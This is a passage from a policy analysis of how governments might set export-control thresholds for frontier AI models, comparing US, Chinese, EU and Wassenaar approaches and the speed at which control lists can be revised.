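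Other critics objected to private rules on a matter of public safety. *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the decision "baffling" and criticised "secret, voluntary rules". More than two dozen organisations from the left and right asked for the framework's release, according to Semafor. On 7 August the legal group Protect Democracy requested the framework's text, the list of participants and the legal authority for the programme. It then sued four agencies to obtain them. Protect Democracy's *Office of the National Cyber Director Complaint* (2026) argues that the records are needed urgently because new models are already going through the review.

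The government has kept both the benchmarking process and the framework secret. The order classifies the benchmarking process, with good reason, since a published set of hacking problems could help attackers and would soon appear in training data. It does not classify the framework, but a White House official told Axios that the administration would not necessarily "broadcast" material just because it was unclassified. The government could publish the definition of a covered model, the procedure and the rights of developers without revealing any test problems. It had still not published the framework by 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed the models the framework covers among the unanswered questions.

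Some critics also doubt that the system is voluntary. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group on 26 June at the government's request, and received approval for a broad launch in July. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that companies comply because they saw the Commerce Department impose export controls on Anthropic's models that month. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* says those controls followed no formal test or agreed threshold. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, also called the arrangement a de facto licensing regime. If these critics are right, a developer near the classified threshold faces much of the uncertainty of a licence requirement without the published entry that normally comes with one.

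*Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) also objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside can catch mistakes. It proposes bringing in research centres that the government funds but does not run directly, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory. These centres have secure facilities and staff with the right skills, and do not depend on money from AI developers. The agencies would still make the final decision.

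Approved centres could do the same for an export control entry by testing a model against secret problems and giving the exporter a score. Other countries' licensing offices could not apply a threshold they were not allowed to see, so they would need access to the same test or would have to accept the American result. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reports that it was unclear whether any foreign government would qualify even as a trusted partner.

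## Can the tests be combined, or replaced by naming the model?

A government can combine several tests, restricting a model if it meets any of them or only if it meets all of them. It can also treat a figure as a presumption that the developer may rebut, or restrict particular models by name without publishing any figure. China has drafted a rule under which meeting any one test is enough, the European Union uses a presumption in its AI Act, and the United States named two models in June 2026. Researchers have also proposed a two-stage design, in which officials use training compute to choose which models to test and the results to determine which ones need a licence.

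### "Any" and "all"

Suppose there are 100 models, ten of them dangerous. A compute threshold covers nine of the dangerous models and half of the harmless ones. A capability evaluation flags eight of the dangerous models and 5 per cent of the harmless ones. If the two tests make their mistakes independently, the average results are as follows.

| Rule | Dangerous models covered (of 10) | Harmless models covered (of 90) |
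|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold alone | 9 | 45 |
| Evaluation alone | 8 | 4.5 |
| Either test is enough | 9.8 | 47 |
| Both tests are necessary | 7.2 | 2.3 |

An "either" rule misses almost no dangerous models, but the licensing office has to handle the false alarms from both tests. A "both" rule keeps the workload small but misses nearly three dangerous models in ten. It is also easier to avoid, because a developer only has to stay below one threshold, as Nvidia did when it slowed the A800's connections. Under an "either" rule, the developer has to stay below every threshold.

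These figures are correct only if the tests fail in different cases. Training compute and parameter count both tend to miss small, efficient models, so combining them gives less protection than calculated. Adding an evaluation helps more because it can identify a dangerous model of any size.

### China's draft of October 2026

On 16 October 2026, China's Ministry of Commerce (商务部, 2026) and Ministry of Science and Technology published Announcement No. 48, a draft revision of the country's catalogue of prohibited and restricted technology exports. The draft would add 40 technologies, 23 in AI and the rest in biomedicine and solar power. Exporters could not send prohibited technologies abroad and would need a licence for restricted ones.

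An annex to the announcement contains the thresholds. According to Token Runner's *Beijing's Turn* (2026), an explainer based on the Chinese documents, entry 266504X restricts a large model that meets any one of three tests:

- its developer trained it with at least 10^26 operations;
- it has at least two trillion parameters;
- its capability is at a leading global level, which a note defines as a place in the world's top ten on mainstream public evaluations at the time of export.

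Rong describes the restricted item as the model's "core technology", which sounds broader than the weights alone.

Other entries depend on the training data. The draft prohibits exports of large models trained on China's "core data" and then offered as a service, and restricts those trained on "important data". Both are categories in Chinese data law, and core data is the more sensitive. A model could therefore need a licence, or be barred from export, even if it is far below all three thresholds.

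For AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks in several steps with limited supervision, the drafters used performance figures. As Rong reports them, the thresholds for restriction include:

- splitting a task into a chain of at least 20 steps, with 80 per cent accuracy in the splitting and 90 per cent success on the steps;
- running at least 60 agents at once, with limits on how long they take and how often they disagree;
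- using at least 200 outside tools and choosing the right one 90 per cent of the time.

Any one of these is enough. A separate set of conditions covers fast decision-making in changing situations, and an agent has to meet all of them. One is beating 90 per cent of people on standard game benchmarks. Rong thinks this could affect the systems that Chinese companies have trained to play games such as *StarCraft II*. All these percentages depend on which tasks the tester chooses, so the agent entries need the same detailed test procedures as any other capability evaluation.

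The draft also prohibits the export of agents designed mainly for critical infrastructure, defence or core government work if they reach the performance figures in the restricted entry. This adds a purpose test to a threshold taken from another entry, which is a common kind of threshold in software entries. Some cyber technologies are listed by what they do. AI-driven generation and mutation of malicious code is on the prohibited list, and AI-assisted discovery of software flaws is on the restricted list.

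### What the draft leaves out

The announcement excludes technology already public through open-source releases, academic papers or similar routes. According to Rong, this would exempt DeepSeek-V4-Pro even though it ranks in the global top ten. Token Runner, however, notes that the ministry has not named any models the entry would cover.

A ministry spokesperson explained the treatment of other cases in *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问*, a set of questions and answers that CCTV News (央视新闻, 2026) published. The deciding question is whether restricted technology moves from China to a foreign country:

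| How a company offers a restricted model abroad | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Customers use it through an app, a website or a programming interface | Outside the control |
| Lightweight deployment on the customer's own device | Outside the control |
| The company installs it on its own cloud servers abroad | Automatic licence available |
| The company publishes it as open source | Automatic licence available |
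| Other local deployment abroad | Licence needed |

The public-domain exclusions in older regimes leave open whether publishing a restricted model for the first time is an export that needs a licence. Under the Chinese draft it is, but the licence is automatic, which the spokesperson said would amount to little more than filing the paperwork. Once the model is public, later transfers fall outside the control.

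If the exemption for lightweight deployment covers compressed or distilled versions of a restricted model, a company could send abroad a small model with much of the original's ability. A model that runs on a customer's device has to be stored there, so the customer receives at least some of the weights. The ministry presumably had phone and laptop features in mind, but the final text would need to limit how capable an exempt version may be.

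### Registration before the list is final

Companies already have to register exports of the listed technologies. The duty began on 16 October and lasts until the revised catalogue takes effect. It covers exports that had started but were not complete, and applies when:

- a company transfers ownership of the technology abroad;
- a company licenses it for use abroad;
- the owner or actual controller of the technology becomes a foreign entity;
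- the Ministry of Commerce specifically requires registration, for example by notice.

The exporter decides whether its technology is on the list, then reports the parties, the destination, the technology and its use, and the expected value. The exporter has to register the transfer but doesn't need a licence, so the state learns about it without having to approve it. The last item on the list lets officials add cases without rewriting the announcement, much as an American is-informed letter does.

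The rule on changes of ownership reflects a recent dispute. Manus, which developed an AI agent in China, moved its headquarters and core staff to Singapore in 2025, and Meta agreed to buy it that December. Chinese authorities blocked the purchase in April 2026, and Manus said in August that it would remain independent. Rong argues that the case pushed the government towards formal export rules for AI. Such a sale can put a model under foreign control without anyone sending a file across a border.

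MiniMax, a Chinese AI developer, told the Hong Kong stock exchange on 23 October that it had registered the open-source release and overseas licensing of some of its models, according to Token Runner. The public could comment on the draft catalogue until 15 November, but the registration duty lasts until a final catalogue takes effect. The spokesperson also promised to adjust the catalogue as technology develops and remove items that are no longer advanced.

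### A place in the top ten

The top-ten test in China's draft is a relative threshold: whether a model is controlled depends on how it ranks against others. The two fixed figures beside it will mean something different in 2028, but the ranking will adjust as models improve, so officials would not have to predict algorithmic progress or write a harder pass mark every year. The test also limits their workload, because a single ranking can cover at most ten models at a time, and only some of those would be Chinese.

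The disadvantage is that a model's legal status depends on what competitors do. Suppose a Chinese developer's closed model ranks ninth in March. If two American companies release better models in April, it drops to eleventh and no longer needs a licence under this test, although its weights have not changed. A developer that expects this can wait until it no longer needs a licence. The reverse can also happen. If a ranking had dropped Mythos 5 and Fable 5 when Anthropic disabled them in June 2026, models below them would have moved up by up to two places, so an American order could have brought a Chinese model under China's licence requirement.

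Different tests rank the same models differently. Guancha's (观察者网) *从DeepSeek到K3* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 came first on Frontend Code Arena, a leaderboard for website programming, with 1,679 points, ahead of Claude Fable 5 (1,631) and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (1,618). But on Cybergym, Kimi K3 scored about three points below Fable 5. "Mainstream public evaluations" could include either test, an average of many tests, or a leaderboard on which users vote for the answers they prefer.

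If a top-ten place on any mainstream ranking is enough to make a model subject to control, five rankings could cover up to 50 models. If the exporter may choose the ranking, it will look for one that places its model outside the top ten. A workable entry would name the rankings and explain how to combine them.

A rule that controls the top ten models would also have to specify what counts as one model, because developers often release several versions together, in different sizes or with different reasoning settings. Four companies with three strong versions each could take the top twelve places, which would leave a fifth company's best model uncontrolled even though only four developers were ahead of it. Counting only each company's best version would bring the fifth company's model back under control.

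Small differences in score can decide a model's rank. Humanity's Last Exam has 2,500 questions, so a score of about 43 per cent has a margin of error of roughly 1.9 percentage points. Kimi K3, Qwen3.8-Max and the August release of DeepSeek-V4-Pro are within 0.9 points of each other on that exam. If they were ranked around tenth place, chance could determine which of them needed a licence.

A model that nobody has publicly evaluated has no rank. A company might copy a new model to a foreign subsidiary months before release, when outside testers have not seen it. The compute and parameter tests would still apply to that transfer, which is a good reason to keep them as alternatives. A closed model below both thresholds would not be controlled until it appeared on a leaderboard, and by then the weights would already be abroad.

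### Other relative thresholds

A top-ten rule fixes the number of models covered and lets their quality vary, while a rule based on distance from the leader does the opposite. Suppose the best model scores 60 on some index and eleven others score between 57 and 59. The top-ten rule excludes two models that are almost as good as the leader, while a rule covering every model within five points of the leader includes all twelve. If instead nine models score above 55 and the tenth scores 40, the top-ten rule covers the tenth and the five-point rule doesn't.

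Kumar and Manning's moving compute threshold, set at a tenth of the largest training run, is a distance rule of this kind. It avoids the argument over leaderboards, but officials need to know how much compute the world's largest run used, and its developer may keep that figure secret. One unusually wasteful run would also raise the threshold for everyone.

ECCN 4E091, the rescinded American entry, compared closed models with the best open-weight one. Of these relative rules, it is the closest to the foreign availability criterion, because it exempts a model from control when buyers can download something comparable. A top-ten rule ignores what buyers can download. If the seven best models were all open-weight, a closed model in eighth place would still need a licence, even though foreign buyers could download seven better ones.

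A relative threshold, like any that rises with the frontier, is better at protecting a lead than at containing a fixed danger. In China's draft, the thresholds of 10^26 for training compute and two trillion for parameters would still cover some models that had fallen out of the top ten, but a model below both would no longer be subject to any controls once it fell to eleventh place.

### The European presumption

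The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, has a classification procedure that could work in an export rule. The Act itself applies to models that companies offer on the EU market, wherever the models were developed, and requires no licence for sending weights out of the Union.

The Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", including testing the model, reducing serious risks, reporting incidents and protecting the model against theft. A model belongs in this class if it has "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models.

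Training compute comes in as a presumption. If a developer used more than 10^25 FLOP, the law assumes that the model has high-impact capabilities. The procedure then works as follows:

1. The developer notifies the European Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold, or of learning that it will meet it.
2. With the notification, it may argue that its model exceptionally poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics.
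3. The Commission accepts or rejects the argument. If it rejects it, the model stays in the class.
4. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists.
5. A developer whose model the Commission has designated can ask for a reassessment after six months, if it has new and detailed reasons.

To designate a model, the Commission uses the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act: the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data, training compute, the kinds of input and output, results on benchmarks and other evaluations, the model's reach in the EU market, and the number of registered end users. The law presumes a large reach if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access. The annex does not weight the criteria or specify how many a model must meet.

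Developers can apply the compute threshold themselves, often before training begins. A regulator can designate models that the threshold misses, and a developer can rebut the classification of a model that the threshold covers by mistake. The developer of a very large but mediocre model could submit its poor benchmark results, since the rule is meant to cover models that match the leading ones. The burden of proof is on the developer, which usually has the best information.

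DeepSeek-V4-Pro is a capable model close to the 10^25 FLOP presumption. Its pre-training used roughly 9.4 × 10^24 FLOP, so another 6 per cent in later training would take it past the threshold. V4-Flash, at about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, would probably stay below the threshold unless its later training was very large. Its strong results on Cybergym make it the sort of model for which a designation power is useful.

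Because a fixed compute figure goes out of date, the Act requires the Commission to amend the thresholds when necessary through delegated acts, a form of secondary legislation. The European Parliament or the Council, which represents the member states, can object within three months and can extend that period by another three.

An export version would need to replace the number of European business users, which doesn't measure danger abroad, with evidence of particular abilities, such as finding software flaws. Timing is a bigger problem. The Commission can designate a model after its release because the duties apply to what the developer does from then on, but a licence requirement that begins after someone has sent the weights to another country is too late for that transfer.

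### Filter first, then test

Heim and Koessler, and later Pistillo and colleagues, recommend using training compute to find the models that deserve closer examination. An export rule based on this recommendation would have two thresholds. A developer would notify the authorities when a model's training compute passed the lower threshold, which is cheaper to test. An approved laboratory would then evaluate the model, and the rule would require a licence only if the model scored above the capability threshold.

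This is an "all" rule, since a model has to exceed both figures. The filter has to be low enough to include nearly every dangerous model, because nobody will test the rest. Suppose officials believe that a dangerous capability currently takes 10^26 FLOP to reach and want a filter that works for two years. With efficiency gains of threefold to tenfold a year, the filter has to start between 1.1 × 10^25 and 10^24 FLOP.

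A low compute filter means testing more models. Kumar and Manning's median forecast implies 32 new models above 10^25 FLOP during 2026. At METR's usual pace of one or two weeks per model, testing them all would take one laboratory 32 to 64 weeks, so one might just manage the year's models and two would be safer. The forecast counts later versions as the same model, so retesting major updates could easily double the workload.

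The rule also has to cover the period before the laboratory reports. If a developer may export the weights during that time, it can do so in the first week. A safer version would prohibit transfers from the moment the model passes the filter until the test is complete, and would set a deadline for the laboratory.

The rule should state what happens if the deadline is missed. If the model can then be exported, a shortage of testers would let untested models escape the control. If the model stays controlled, a slow laboratory can make the exporter of a harmless model lose a sale. The government faces the same choice when a score is uncertain. A cautious government might require the exporter to show that the testing was thorough before it accepts a low score and lifts the restriction. This would resemble the European presumption, with a laboratory report as the main evidence for rebutting it.

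Officials would still miss dangerous models below the filter. They would miss fewer if they had the power to order a test of a particular model, for instance after a researcher reported that a small model could write working exploits. A separate, lower filter for biological models would also help. Both measures depend on someone noticing the model or its training data in time.

### Restricting a model by name

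Some control lists already name their items. The Australia Group, a regime for chemical and biological goods, lists pathogens such as Ebola virus by name and chemicals by their registry numbers. An exporter of a listed chemical does not need to measure how poisonous it is, because the regime's experts have judged the danger and the substance with that registry number does not change.

AI models change much more often. Whoever drafts an order restricting "Claude Mythos 5" has to decide whether it covers the next update, a version with additional training, or a smaller model distilled from it. A digital fingerprint identifies one set of files exactly, but altering a single weight changes the fingerprint. The Australia Group faced a similar problem with genetic engineering, and it also lists genetic elements from dangerous pathogens, as well as organisms that contain those elements. An order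 on weights would have to cover derivatives and set some limit on how distant a covered derivative may be.

In the United States, BIS can restrict a named product through an is-informed letter if it sees an unacceptable risk of a prohibited military or other use. Several of the provisions that allow such letters also let officials give notice orally if they follow it with a written notice within two working days.

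BIS has used such letters as a temporary measure. In August 2022, Nvidia told investors that the government had imposed a licence requirement on its A100 and H100 chips for China and Russia. The requirement also covered future Nvidia chips that matched or exceeded the A100 in both processing and chip-to-chip speed. This threshold was a rough control parameter that Nvidia could apply to its next products, but competitors could not look it up. About six weeks later, BIS published the general rule that created entry 3A090.

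#### The order on Mythos 5 and Fable 5

The order that Anthropic received on 12 June 2026 went beyond transfers of weights by also ending customers' remote use of both models, whether or not such use is legally an export. The Shenzhen trade promotion centre's weekly bulletin for local traders, *贸易相关措施与法律服务周报【2026年第22期（总168期）】* (深圳市商务发展促进中心, 2026), listed the order on 22 June as an American ban on foreign use of two AI models.

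The Commerce Department allowed a partial release on 26 June and withdrew the requirement on 30 June, 18 days after imposing it. The Shenzhen centre's 6 July bulletin included the withdrawal. An amendment to a published list could not have taken effect and been repealed so quickly. The government could restrict the models while it decided what to do, without leaving an outdated threshold in the regulations.

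Members of Congress asked whether other models had the same capability. An order that names a model sets no standard for answering that, but if a control uses a published threshold, anyone with the relevant data can check other models against it. For example, a control on models that score at least 80 per cent on a stated cyber test would apply to OpenAI's and Google's models on the same terms as Anthropic's.

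Later results suggest that any lead in capability was short-lived. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, released in mid-July, came close to Fable 5 on Cybergym, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro's August release roughly matched Fable 5. Both are open-weight models from China. But Cybergym covers only one kind of cyber task, and DeepSeek's comparison does not include Mythos 5. The order may therefore have concerned abilities that the Chinese models lacked, but outsiders cannot tell without a stated reason.

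If the government restricts one company's model but not a competitor's similar model, the company loses customers to the competitor, and those customers get much the same ability anyway. Developers also learn little about how to avoid future restrictions. They might delay a release, weaken a model's cyber skills or ask officials for informal approval, without knowing which would help.

Challenging an order in court is difficult. The Export Control Reform Act exempts most actions under it from the Administrative Procedure Act, the law companies normally use to argue that an agency's decision was arbitrary. A company can still claim that officials violated the Constitution or exceeded the powers Congress gave them, but these arguments are narrower than claiming that the agency misjudged a model or ignored a comparable one.

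Two changes could fix some of these faults without slowing the letter down. It could expire after a fixed period, say 90 days, unless BIS published an entry covering comparable models. It could also state the capability that concerned officials and the test they used, without the dangerous details. The exporter would then know what to change, and competitors would know whether their own models were likely to be restricted next.

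### Three models under four designs

The differences are easiest to see with three imaginary closed models, none of which uses restricted data:

- The large weak model has 2.4 trillion parameters, took 3 × 10^25 FLOP to train and ranks far outside the top ten.
- The small strong model has 30 billion parameters and took 5 × 10^24 FLOP. It is excellent at finding software flaws but ranks outside the general top ten.
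- The matching model has 1.2 trillion parameters and took 5 × 10^25 FLOP. It ranks in the top ten and has the same abilities, including strong cyber skills, as an open-weight model that anyone can download.

The table assumes that an export rule uses the European procedure, and that the two-stage design has a 10^25 FLOP filter and a cyber test.

| Design | Large weak model | Small strong model | Model that matches a published one |
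|---|---|---|---|
| Any of China's three tests | Covered by parameter count | Missed | Covered by rank |
| Presumption and designation | Covered unless the developer rebuts | Covered only after designation | Covered; rebuttal is difficult |
| Filter, then test | Tested and released | Missed | Tested and covered |
| Order by name | Covered only if officials name it | Covered only if officials name it | Covered only if officials name it |

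Officials can apply the controls to a small but capable model by designating it or naming it, but they first have to learn that it exists and what it can do. They could get that information from voluntary testing, outside researchers or a registration duty like China's. Extending the two-stage design's evaluation to every model would also find it, but would mean testing thousands of harmless ones.

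Three of the four designs control the matching model even though a foreign buyer can download its equivalent. China's public-domain exemption covers the published model but not a closed model with the same abilities. The European standard does not account for availability, since a model can match the most advanced ones whether or not some of those are free to download. To exempt the matching model, the drafters would have to add an exclusion like the one in 4E091 but base it on test results instead of training compute.

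## Can a list revised once a year by consensus keep pace?

A government that chose one of these designs would want other exporting countries to adopt it too, since a buyer refused weights in one country can look for them in another. For dual-use products, governments usually coordinate through the Wassenaar Arrangement. Its 42 members revise their control lists once a year, and any one of them can block a change.

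### From proposal to law

A member government proposes a change by circulating a new entry, or a new figure for an existing one, to the other members, usually in the first half of the year. Specialists from the member governments review the proposals at several Experts Group meetings during the year. Between meetings, they consult their own licensing offices, defence ministries and manufacturers. Proposals they all accept go to the plenary, the members' annual meeting in Vienna, normally in early December.

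Wassenaar published its new lists on 5 December 2025, the day after the plenary ended, according to the University of Liège's *Chaudfontaine Newsletter* (2025). Getting the changes into national law takes longer.

In the EU, the European Commission replaces the common list through a delegated act. The explanatory memorandum to the Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation* (2025) records that member states told the Commission on 23 May 2025 which extra items they had accepted, that the Commission consulted their experts on 12 June, and that it adopted the list on 8 September. The European Parliament and the Council then had two months to object, according to the University of Liège's *Publication of the updated Annex I to Regulation 2021/821 for 2025* (2025). The list appeared in the Official Journal on 14 November and took effect the next day.

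The table tracks one decision from each of three plenaries, beginning with the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2023 Outcomes* (2023). The last publication date comes from AEB.

| Plenary ended | Example of a decision | EU list published | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 November 2023 | New controls on equipment for making certain electronic components | 7 November 2024 | 343 days |
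| 5 December 2024 | New controls on technology for making metal powders for 3D printing | 14 November 2025 | 344 days |
| 4 December 2025 | Revised entries on lasers and imaging sensors | 19 November 2026 | 350 days |

The EU now takes a little over eleven months to adopt Wassenaar changes, with hardly any variation. Some earlier changes took longer. Wassenaar's members agreed to raise the computer threshold to 70 WT in December 2021, and the new figure took effect in the EU 13 months later and in the United States after 15. The 2013 entries on intrusion software reached EU law at the end of 2014. BIS published the US version in October 2021, almost eight years after the plenary, because US negotiators had gone back to Vienna to change the wording.

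A proposal circulated between March and May reaches the plenary seven to nine months later. Adding 11 months for the EU or 15 for the United States brings the total to about 18 to 24 months, if the members agree at the first attempt.

Members revise the list once a year partly out of habit. According to the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2022 Outcomes* (2022), the pandemic prevented any plenary between 2019 and late 2022, yet the members agreed on the 70 WT threshold in December 2021. They could presumably change a single figure between plenaries if they all agreed.

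The Nuclear Suppliers Group and the MTCR amend their lists in much the same way. Government experts review proposals, every member has to agree, and each country then updates its own law. A slow procedure does less harm there, because the range of a dangerous missile does not change from year to year.

### What two years do to a threshold

Suppose the drafters choose 10^26 FLOP because a dangerous capability takes that much training compute on the day they submit their proposal. By the time the entry has legal force, better algorithms will have reduced the compute required. If efficiency triples each year, the threshold will be about 5 times too high after 18 months (3^1.5) and 9 times too high after 24 (3^2). If efficiency grows tenfold each year, the threshold will be about 32 times too high after 18 months and 100 times too high after 24.

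The error keeps growing until a new figure replaces the old one. If the members revised the threshold every year and each revision took two years to reach national law, each figure would be three years old when it was replaced. The table compares these errors with those for the computer threshold, which rose by about 33 per cent a year between 2005 and 2021.

| Yearly change | Error after 18 months | Error after 24 months | Error after 36 months |
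|---|---|---|---|
| 1.33-fold (computer threshold) | 1.5-fold | 1.8-fold | 2.4-fold |
| 3-fold (training compute, slower estimate) | 5-fold | 9-fold | 27-fold |
| 10-fold (training compute, faster estimate) | 32-fold | 100-fold | 1,000-fold |

Wassenaar's procedure was tolerable for computers because a two-year-old figure was wrong by less than a factor of two. The computer threshold also had to rise over time, so a late revision mostly meant unnecessary licences. A training-compute threshold meant to contain a fixed capability has to fall over time, so a late revision allows dangerous models to be exported without a licence.

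Drafters could allow for the delay by proposing the threshold they expect to need in two years. The range from threefold to tenfold implies a threshold between 1.1 × 10^25 and 10^24 FLOP. A figure in the middle, about 3.3 × 10^24, would be wrong by a factor of roughly 3.3 at either extreme, instead of 9 or 100. But it would be hard to defend when proposed, because Wassenaar's criteria include foreign availability, and DeepSeek used about that much compute to pre-train V3, which anyone has been able to download since 2024.

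A capability threshold avoids this arithmetic but can still take effect too late. If a member had proposed a cyber-capability entry on the day of the June 2026 letter to Anthropic, it would have become law in December 2027 under an 18-month procedure. But by August 2026, an open-weight Chinese model had roughly matched Claude Fable 5 on Cybergym.

### Russia's veto

Changes also require the members to agree. Russia belongs to Wassenaar, the MTCR and the Nuclear Suppliers Group, and has been vetoing new entries to their control lists, according to Mark Bromley and Giovanna Maletta of SIPRI, a Stockholm institute that studies arms and arms control. The Commission's memorandum also attributes the small number of changes in 2024 to Russia's behaviour after its invasion of Ukraine.

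The veto has not stopped all work. In 2022 the members adopted controls on supersonic flight technology and a type of motor for submarines. In 2023 they added the equipment for electronic components. The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2024 Outcomes* (2024) announced new controls on sub-orbital spacecraft and the metal-powder technology. The chair's statement for 2025 mentions no new controls. It lists updates, clarifications and the removal of certain temperature sensors and underwater vision systems that the members no longer considered militarily significant.

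Bromley and Maletta report that several major proposals have failed since 2022. These proposals concerned technologies closer to AI. Members had discussed controls on quantum computers, semiconductors and additive manufacturing (industrial 3D printing), and some members and the EU later adopted these controls on their own.

American support has weakened too. In March 2025 the Commerce Department reportedly restricted staff travel to Wassenaar meetings and cut back staff contact with foreign governments. An entry on model weights would be difficult to negotiate without the United States, which has many of the leading developers and wrote the only detailed precedent.

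The next plenary, which will mark Wassenaar's thirtieth anniversary, is due in Vienna in December 2026. Wassenaar had announced no outcome by 5 December.

No member is publicly known to have proposed an entry for AI models or their weights, but members negotiate in confidence, so one may have. Kolja Brockmann of SIPRI finds that the existing rules are open to interpretation when exporters apply them to AI models, and that many governments are unsure how to use them. He suggests new Wassenaar or EU entries for specific sensitive technologies, such as facial recognition, with technical parameters that would help exporters classify the associated models and training data. These entries would cover models built for a particular task but leave out most general-purpose ones.

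Brockmann also recommends that governments publish guidance on when a model counts as "required" technology or "specially designed" software. Governments could issue this guidance much sooner because it doesn't require changing the list, but guidance cannot set a threshold that the list lacks.

### Agreement among fewer countries

Countries that want the same control can adopt it in parallel without waiting for Russia to agree. On 6 September 2024, BIS added entries for quantum computers, advanced chipmaking equipment and several related technologies. Britain, France and Spain had already introduced similar controls. The American rule waived the licence requirement for many exports to countries with equivalent controls, which gave other governments a reason to copy the text.

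The quantum entry shows that such a group can agree on quite a detailed control parameter. It starts at 34 working qubits, the basic units of a quantum computer, and sets a maximum error rate for the operations between them. Larger machines are covered even at higher error rates, because extra qubits can partly make up for less reliable ones.

The EU followed with a common entry in November 2025, fourteen months after the United States. The Commission considers itself unable to adopt EU-wide controls independently of the regimes, except on surveillance technology, according to WorldECR's *EU moves to consolidate export control powers after Russia blocks multilateral agreements* (2025), which reports on a briefing by the European Parliament's research service. The law lets the Commission amend the list only to match commitments that member states have accepted as members of the regimes.

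The member states got around this by declaring that they had all accepted further commitments "also as members of the Wassenaar Arrangement", although Wassenaar's own list did not include the items. The new controls took effect 176 days after the Commission received that declaration. The EU used the procedure again for its 2026 update, which contains more commitments of this kind, as The Brussels Times reported. The EU could add an entry for model weights in the same way, but only if all 27 governments supported it, so the procedure still requires consensus, though among fewer governments than Wassenaar does.

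Individual member states can move sooner. Hogan Lovells, a law firm, names seven with national lists for emerging technologies: France, the Netherlands, Spain, Italy, Germany, Finland and Sweden. It notes that the lists may differ in wording, legal form and coverage. Under EU law, a government may also require a licence for an item on another member's national list, and the Commission publishes a compilation of these lists for this purpose, according to Global Sanctions' *EU publishes compilation of national dual-use control lists* (2026).

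The drawback is uneven coverage. WorldECR reports the Commission's concern about "an incoherent patchwork" and about forum shopping, in which a company moves an item to the EU country with the weakest rules and exports it from there. Moving a machine requires at least transport and paperwork. A company could copy model weights from a server in Paris to one in another member state within hours, and this normally wouldn't count as an export because the weights would still be inside the EU.

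Parallel controls also have political drawbacks. Bromley and Maletta argue that governments acting outside the regimes bypass the technical evaluation and information exchange that members developed over decades. When one country uses controls to gain a trade advantage, others may retaliate, as the United States and China have done over chips and critical minerals. If a coalition openly aimed controls on weights at China, China might respond by restricting something the coalition needs.

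### Temporary entries

The fastest control is an order to one company. The June 2026 letter to Anthropic needed no agreement from other countries and no published list entry. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes it as an unprecedented use of export controls on AI models. The United States can also use a holding category known as 0Y521, which is slower but more open.

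BIS created the 0Y521 category in 2012 for items that are not yet on the control list but offer a significant military or intelligence advantage, or that the government wants to control for foreign policy reasons. The Y stands for the letter that fits the product, so software becomes 0D521 and technology 0E521. Once BIS publishes a description of the item, exporters need a licence for almost every destination. The classification lapses after a year. BIS can extend it for up to two more years, one year at a time, but only if the United States has proposed a control to the relevant regime. Any further extension requires a senior official to decide that national security or foreign policy justifies it.

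The timing roughly suits Wassenaar, where a proposal takes 18 to 24 months to become law. An item would need at least one extension, and three years leave some room for a second round of negotiation.

BIS first used 0Y521 for AI in January 2020, when it listed software for training neural networks to recognise objects in satellite images. It extended the listing a year later. An extension requires a proposal to a regime, so the United States must have asked other governments to control this software too. This is the closest known case to a member proposing an AI entry. The listing described a specific combination of functions, including a graphical interface for selecting examples of the object, and had no performance threshold. A developer could probably have avoided the control by leaving out one of the functions.

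A temporary listing for model weights could set a training-compute figure or a test score as the threshold, so developers could tell whether their models were covered. But other countries would not have to adopt it, so foreign competitors could keep exporting similar models while American companies waited for licences.

An expiry date is useful for a threshold that goes out of date quickly, because officials have to choose a new figure or let the old one lapse. In 1998 Wassenaar's members limited the mass-market exemption for encryption to keys of 64 bits, for two years, and they dropped the limit in December 2000. In a body that needs unanimity, where a single member can normally block the removal of an obsolete entry, an expiry date instead lets a single member end the entry by refusing to renew it. Russia is a member of Wassenaar, so an expiry date on an entry for weights would give it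 a regular opportunity to remove that entry.

### Moving the figure without renegotiating the entry

A government could define a controlled model in the main rule and let officials change the threshold separately. The Commission can change the AI Act's threshold this way unless the Parliament or the Council objects. BIS can usually amend American thresholds by regulation, without a new act of Congress, although the old computer law still requires a report first. These powers shorten the national part of the delay, but not the seven to nine months of negotiation in Vienna, unless Wassenaar's members also agree to let each government update the threshold alone. National thresholds would then soon differ.

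Indexing avoids repeated decisions by tying the threshold to something that changes. The index might be the compute of the largest known training run, a place in a ranking, or the best open-weight model, as in the American rule of January 2025. The members would need consensus only once, to adopt the formula. After that, a member that disliked a new value could not block it.

Governments would have to agree on who calculates the index, though, and they have usually preferred fixed references. The machine-tool entries cite a particular edition of an ISO standard, so a new edition does not change what is controlled until governments decide it should. An index published by a private research group would let people outside government move a legal threshold in 42 countries. Exporters also could not check an index that relied on estimates of secret training runs.

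A simple calendar formula has no such problem. The entry could, for example, divide the threshold by 5.5 every January, a rate midway between the threefold and tenfold estimates. Exporters could calculate the figure years ahead. If the true yearly gain were threefold or tenfold, the threshold would be wrong by a factor of about 3.3 after two years and about 20 after five. The members would therefore have to check the rate every two or three years, and a veto could block a correction to a bad formula.

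### The case for slow agreement

György Molnár, who heads Wassenaar's secretariat, argues in *General Debate Statement* (Molnár, 2026) that common lists build confidence and make cooperation easier, both between governments and with industry. Governments outside the arrangement can also use the lists, and Wassenaar holds regular discussions with 45 partner countries, so a figure that all the members adopt can spread well beyond them.

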